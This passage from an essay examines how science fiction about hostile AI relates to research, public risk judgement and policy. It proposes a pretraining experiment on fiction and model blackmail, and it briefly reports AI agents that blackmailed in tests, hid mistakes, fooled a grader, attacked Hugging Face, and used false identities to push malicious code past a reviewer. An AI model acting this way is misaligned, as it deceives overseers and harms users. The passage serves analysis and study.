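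That is speculative, because *Story Imprinting* tested short, repetitive stories in a separate stage of training, whereas in pretraining a few stories of any one kind are mixed with an enormous amount of other text. Still, the study weakens the inference that if Claude learned this in pretraining, it learned it from science fiction, since crime novels and office dramas also contain plenty of human blackmailers.

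### An experiment that would isolate fiction

In the discussion of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Turner said he was less interested in further tests that train a finished model on gloomy documents. He wanted researchers to scatter such text through the pretraining data and see whether the effect remained strong. Tice and colleagues have now done that for text about AI in general. To do it for fiction, researchers could train four models on the same data with these changes:

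| | Keep non-fiction about hostile AI | Remove non-fiction about hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fiction about hostile AI | Model A | Model B |
| Remove fiction about hostile AI | Model C | Model D |

Researchers would have to replace the stories they removed with others of similar length and quality, because a model learns more than plot from fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with and without novels, and found that BERT learned about characters from the fiction. If researchers removed stories without replacing them, they might damage a model's general understanding of people and mistake the result for an effect of removing the villains.

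Suppose model A misbehaved in 40% of tests, B in 30%, C in 38% and D in 28%. Removing the fiction would lower the rate by only 2 percentage points, whether or not the non-fiction stayed in, while removing the non-fiction would lower it by 10. If C scored 30% and B 38%, the evidence for the headlines would be much stronger. Testing a fifth model, trained without stories about human blackmailers and traitors, would show whether it mattered that the characters in the other stories were machines.

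Each model should then go through the same later training, because Tice and colleagues' results changed so much at that stage. They estimate that one of their models costs about $35,000 to train, so training four models three times each, to allow for chance, would cost about $420,000. A research group could afford that, but models of that size can only answer questions about blackmail, not act as agents. Testing whether fiction makes an agent more likely to commit blackmail would require repeating the experiment with much larger models, which probably only an AI company could pay for.

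Sorting the text could be harder than paying for the training, because stories about hostile machines also appear in nonfiction. A model that had never trained on the script of *The Terminator* would still learn the story from a film review that retells it or a safety researcher's essay that uses Skynet as an example.

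## Does fiction help or harm public judgement of the risk?

Stories about hostile machines can help people notice a danger, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is or what form it would take. They can mislead even people who know the stories are invented, because they affect which futures come to mind and which sound ridiculous.

### The good-story bias

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we probably overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are. He calls this the good-story bias. His example is a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nobody to replace it. It wouldn't be much fun to watch, but that ending may be much more likely than one in which heroes drive off an invasion of robot warriors. He suggests that people who suspect themselves of this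 bias should give more weight to dull futures and less to dramatic ones.

A war against robot overlords makes a good plot. So does forced assimilation, because someone can rescue the victim, as Picard's crew rescue him. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no villain or battle, so by Bostrom's reasoning, people are likely to worry too much about the Borg and too little about institutions that gradually stop depending on humans.

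Bostrom offered this as a supposition, and the surveys and experiments on audiences don't establish that the bias exists. Many real events have made good films, so even if the bias exists, it is a reason to ignore any plausibility a film adds to a scenario, but not to rate the scenario lower than the other evidence warrants.

Experts may be open to the same bias. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The researcher said these stories make catastrophe easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. The warning fairly applies to Bostrom's paperclip maker, which is memorable for much the same reasons as a film villain.

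### Treating an invented case as data

Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that when he tried to explain advanced AI, people usually began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't believe these stories, but they would ask whether building a very clever AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film recorded something that had happened on another planet.

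Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much cleverer, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was using events in a novel to argue about real technology.

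He also uses the Borg as an example, arguing that people who have seen a few on television form a category and then expect anyone with a brain-computer interface to be cold and uncompassionate. He calls this a stereotype based on "literally zero evidence". There is now some evidence, since dozens of people have such implants. One of them, Casey Harrell, has used his to talk again. His case is a better starting point than a fictional drone, though it doesn't show what a far more powerful device would do to its user.

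A story also bundles many separate claims under one short name. In the Borg-style scenario, machines want human bodies and minds, act as one, use open force and change their victims from within. If each of these four claims had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen. Someone who asks "Will AI be like the Borg?" may not notice that they are asking about all four at once.

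Yudkowsky makes a similar point by measuring evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds of a claim. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix*, with people in capsules, as one possibility among about 2^100. Raising its odds to about one to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and ten more bits would raise them to 256 to one in its favour. The figure of 100 is only illustrative, but the example shows that most of the evidence is needed to find the possibilities that deserve attention, and people who start from a film focus on one without that evidence.

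Yoshua Bengio shows how to forecast without a plot. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society and its laws don't change much:

- P_A: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI.
- P_B: if so, someone would deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- P_C: if so, someone would give it instructions that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
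- P_D: if either of those happened, existing defences would protect us.

The risk is then roughly

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7%. It is crude, partly because it treats deliberate misuse and misalignment as independent. But a reader who thinks the defences are weaker can change that one number and recalculate the risk, which a novel doesn't allow because its author has to choose one outcome and make it convincing.

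Experts do seem to disagree mainly about steps like these. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Across all topics, the speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. The study didn't examine fiction, but films could easily supply such claims, for instance that a machine turns hostile once it becomes self-aware.

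Yudkowsky probably exaggerates how strongly films influence people. He relies on psychological experiments in which glimpsing a single word affected people's later judgements, and other researchers have since failed to repeat several well-known results of that kind. But even if films have little influence on viewers, a fictional example is not evidence about the world.

### Warnings that sound like films

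Bengio told the BBC in 2019 that the *Terminator* films didn't fit how people were building AI or would build it in the foreseeable future. But The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns again that it could lead to the end* reports that in October 2025 he made a film comparison himself, saying AI could learn to deceive its users in pursuit of its own goals, "exactly" like the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

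Bengio had changed his mind about timing, not about films. In his FAQ, he explains that he used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but shortened this to 5 to 20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. His comparison with *2001* is fair about deception, but "exactly" is too strong. HAL 9000 murders most of his crew, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly hid mistakes or tried to fool a grader. Bengio also doesn't think disaster is inevitable. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he was "more and more confident" of finding a technical solution in a reasonable number of years.

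*The Terminator* shows viewers a machine that hates humans, robots with visible metal bodies, and a war that humans have some hope of winning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies and showed no hatred, so anyone watching for robots like those in the film would have missed them. Futurism's *Final Destination* reports that Bengio also warned of subtler dangers than a robot uprising, such as today's misinformation and manipulation escalating.

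Films can also make serious warnings sound silly. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, write that films such as *I, Robot* have fuelled "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday. As evidence, they cite an open letter, signed by almost 34,000 people, that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. But the signatories included Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had technical reasons, and the number of signatures doesn't show that anyone signed because of a film.

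Hilliard and colleagues also call the threat low because experienced forecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. But the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude standard. A 3% chance is 300,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, since one figure is for a single flight and the other for the whole of humanity, but 3% hardly seems low when the outcome is extinction.

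The usual objection to Price's principle is that anyone could use it to block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price answers that we should listen to people with relevant expertise, and that many leading AI scientists are worried and don't think the probability is tiny. His principle therefore doesn't oblige anyone to prepare for the Borg, because scriptwriters invented them. But a danger that experts have argued for on grounds other than fiction deserves attention, even if it resembles a film.

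### What stories are good for

Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also defends fiction. In 2018 he said that the kind of imagination found in science fiction is likely to be extremely important for understanding the range of possible futures. This conflicts less with Yudkowsky's essay than it seems to. If finding the right possibilities is most of the work, people need some way to think of them, and a novel can suggest a possibility even though it can't show how likely it is.

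Fiction as a whole covers a wide range of dangers. Forster wrote about dependence on machines, and Jack Williamson about well-meant instructions that go wrong, decades before researchers studied either. But most people know only a few blockbusters. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imagination is that it stops us from using our own, and that seems a bigger danger for someone who has seen only *The Terminator* than for someone who has read widely.

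A story can also be a quick way to explain how something might go wrong. Bengio uses the 1970 film of *Colossus* to illustrate how hard it is to make a machine understand what its makers really want. He doesn't offer the film as proof, and he mentions Russell's book in the same sentence.

Hadas Gold, CNN's AI correspondent, used a story in much the same way in September. *Humankind Is Already Losing Control Of AI. We Need A Plan* (Gold, 2026) begins with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which people have banned computers because, she writes, "thinking machines" once tried to enslave humanity. She then describes real incidents, including one in which a Claude Mythos model that the British government was testing took on false identities and tried to persuade a human reviewer to accept malicious code. The incidents support her concern about control even without the *Dune* comparison, though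 none of them involved enslaving anyone.

Her summary of *Dune* also shows how such shorthand can lose a story's point. In Herbert's first novel, a character says that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". This warning, like Jill Lepore's, is about the people who own the machines. The machines became the slave masters in later books by Herbert's son and a co-author.

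Dramatic warnings may not be the best way to win support, either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Campaigners who invoke *The Terminator* may attract attention without mobilising people. The test predates the incidents of 2026, and the results might be different now.

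### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that frightening stories about the future draw attention away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total.

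The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

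The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with reading no headlines.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
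| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses. Without an adjustment, about three or four would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

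Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the distraction argument predicts. That change narrowly misses the threshold and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, people also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

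The experiments are weaker evidence about politics. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them, but a minister has limited time and a research fund has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also used news headlines rather than films.

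*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one way the distraction could happen, with talk of catastrophe feeding hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted investors and the resulting rush to build AI worried people. It accepts that talk of catastrophe could distract if speakers discussed only future systems in very abstract terms and played down present harms. That is a reasonable criticism of some speakers, but not of Bengio, who wants a single set of rules to cover both.

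The dispute has affected the language researchers use. Announcing the results online, Hoes wrote that people put present threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the findings, objects strongly to that label. The objection seems right, since the experiments measured what people worry about and could not show whether the worry is only science fiction.

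### Did films move presidents?

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into an American defence computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, his chief military adviser, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

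This is fairly strong evidence that the film prompted the question, and that officials began work because of the question. It is harder to know whether a directive would have come anyway. The film-makers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about insecure computer networks since 1967, so *WarGames* brought an existing expert concern to Reagan, who could act on it. He then checked the story with people who knew the subject, and the directive dealt with break-ins, not with computers that start wars.

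The evidence about President Joe Biden is much weaker. In October 2023 he signed an order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". But the film came out in July 2023, after Biden had met AI experts in June, and by late July seven companies had promised his government that they would test their systems. Reed also said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and learned how software can clone a voice.

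Both anecdotes are good stories, so the good-story bias applies to them too. A president watching a film is more memorable than a president reading a memo, so journalists are likely to repeat the film story more often, regardless of whether the film or the memo had more influence.

### The Borg complex

The Borg have also given critics a name for claiming or assuming that resistance to a technology is futile. L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and ethics, calls this a "Borg complex" in *Borg Complex* (2013), a post on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He lists eight symptoms, including using "Luddite" as a casual insult, dismissing a concern after briefly acknowledging it, and predicting a bleak future for anyone who refuses to adapt.

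One of his examples is Phil Libin, a technology executive who made a "firm prediction" about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small built-in display. Libin said that in as little as three years, looking at the world without such a display would seem barbaric. More than a decade later, most people still don't use one. Sacasas objects that people use such predictions to end discussion and avoid responsibility, since nobody can be blamed for the inevitable. He doesn't say that the predictions are always wrong, and he adds that one may come true partly because people believed it.

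Axbom, a writer on technology, finds all eight symptoms in current talk about AI. Examples include the sayings that you can't put the toothpaste back in the tube and that people who use AI will replace those who don't. The second is both a sales pitch and a threat, though it might well prove right in some jobs.

The label fits slogans like these better than it fits some other claims that AI will be hard to stop. Vinge, for instance, gave competition between countries as a reason. People can test that claim or try to reduce the competition, perhaps through a treaty. The argument becomes a symptom of the Borg complex when someone uses it to show that a treaty isn't worth discussing. Resistance has already had some effect on the data centres that AI needs. Gold reports that 71% of Americans would oppose one near their homes, and that leaders in New York and Pennsylvania are promoting limits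 on construction.

People who fear AI can also have the Borg complex, since Sacasas allows for gloomy and resigned forms of it. Warwick was afraid of the machines but still advised joining them.
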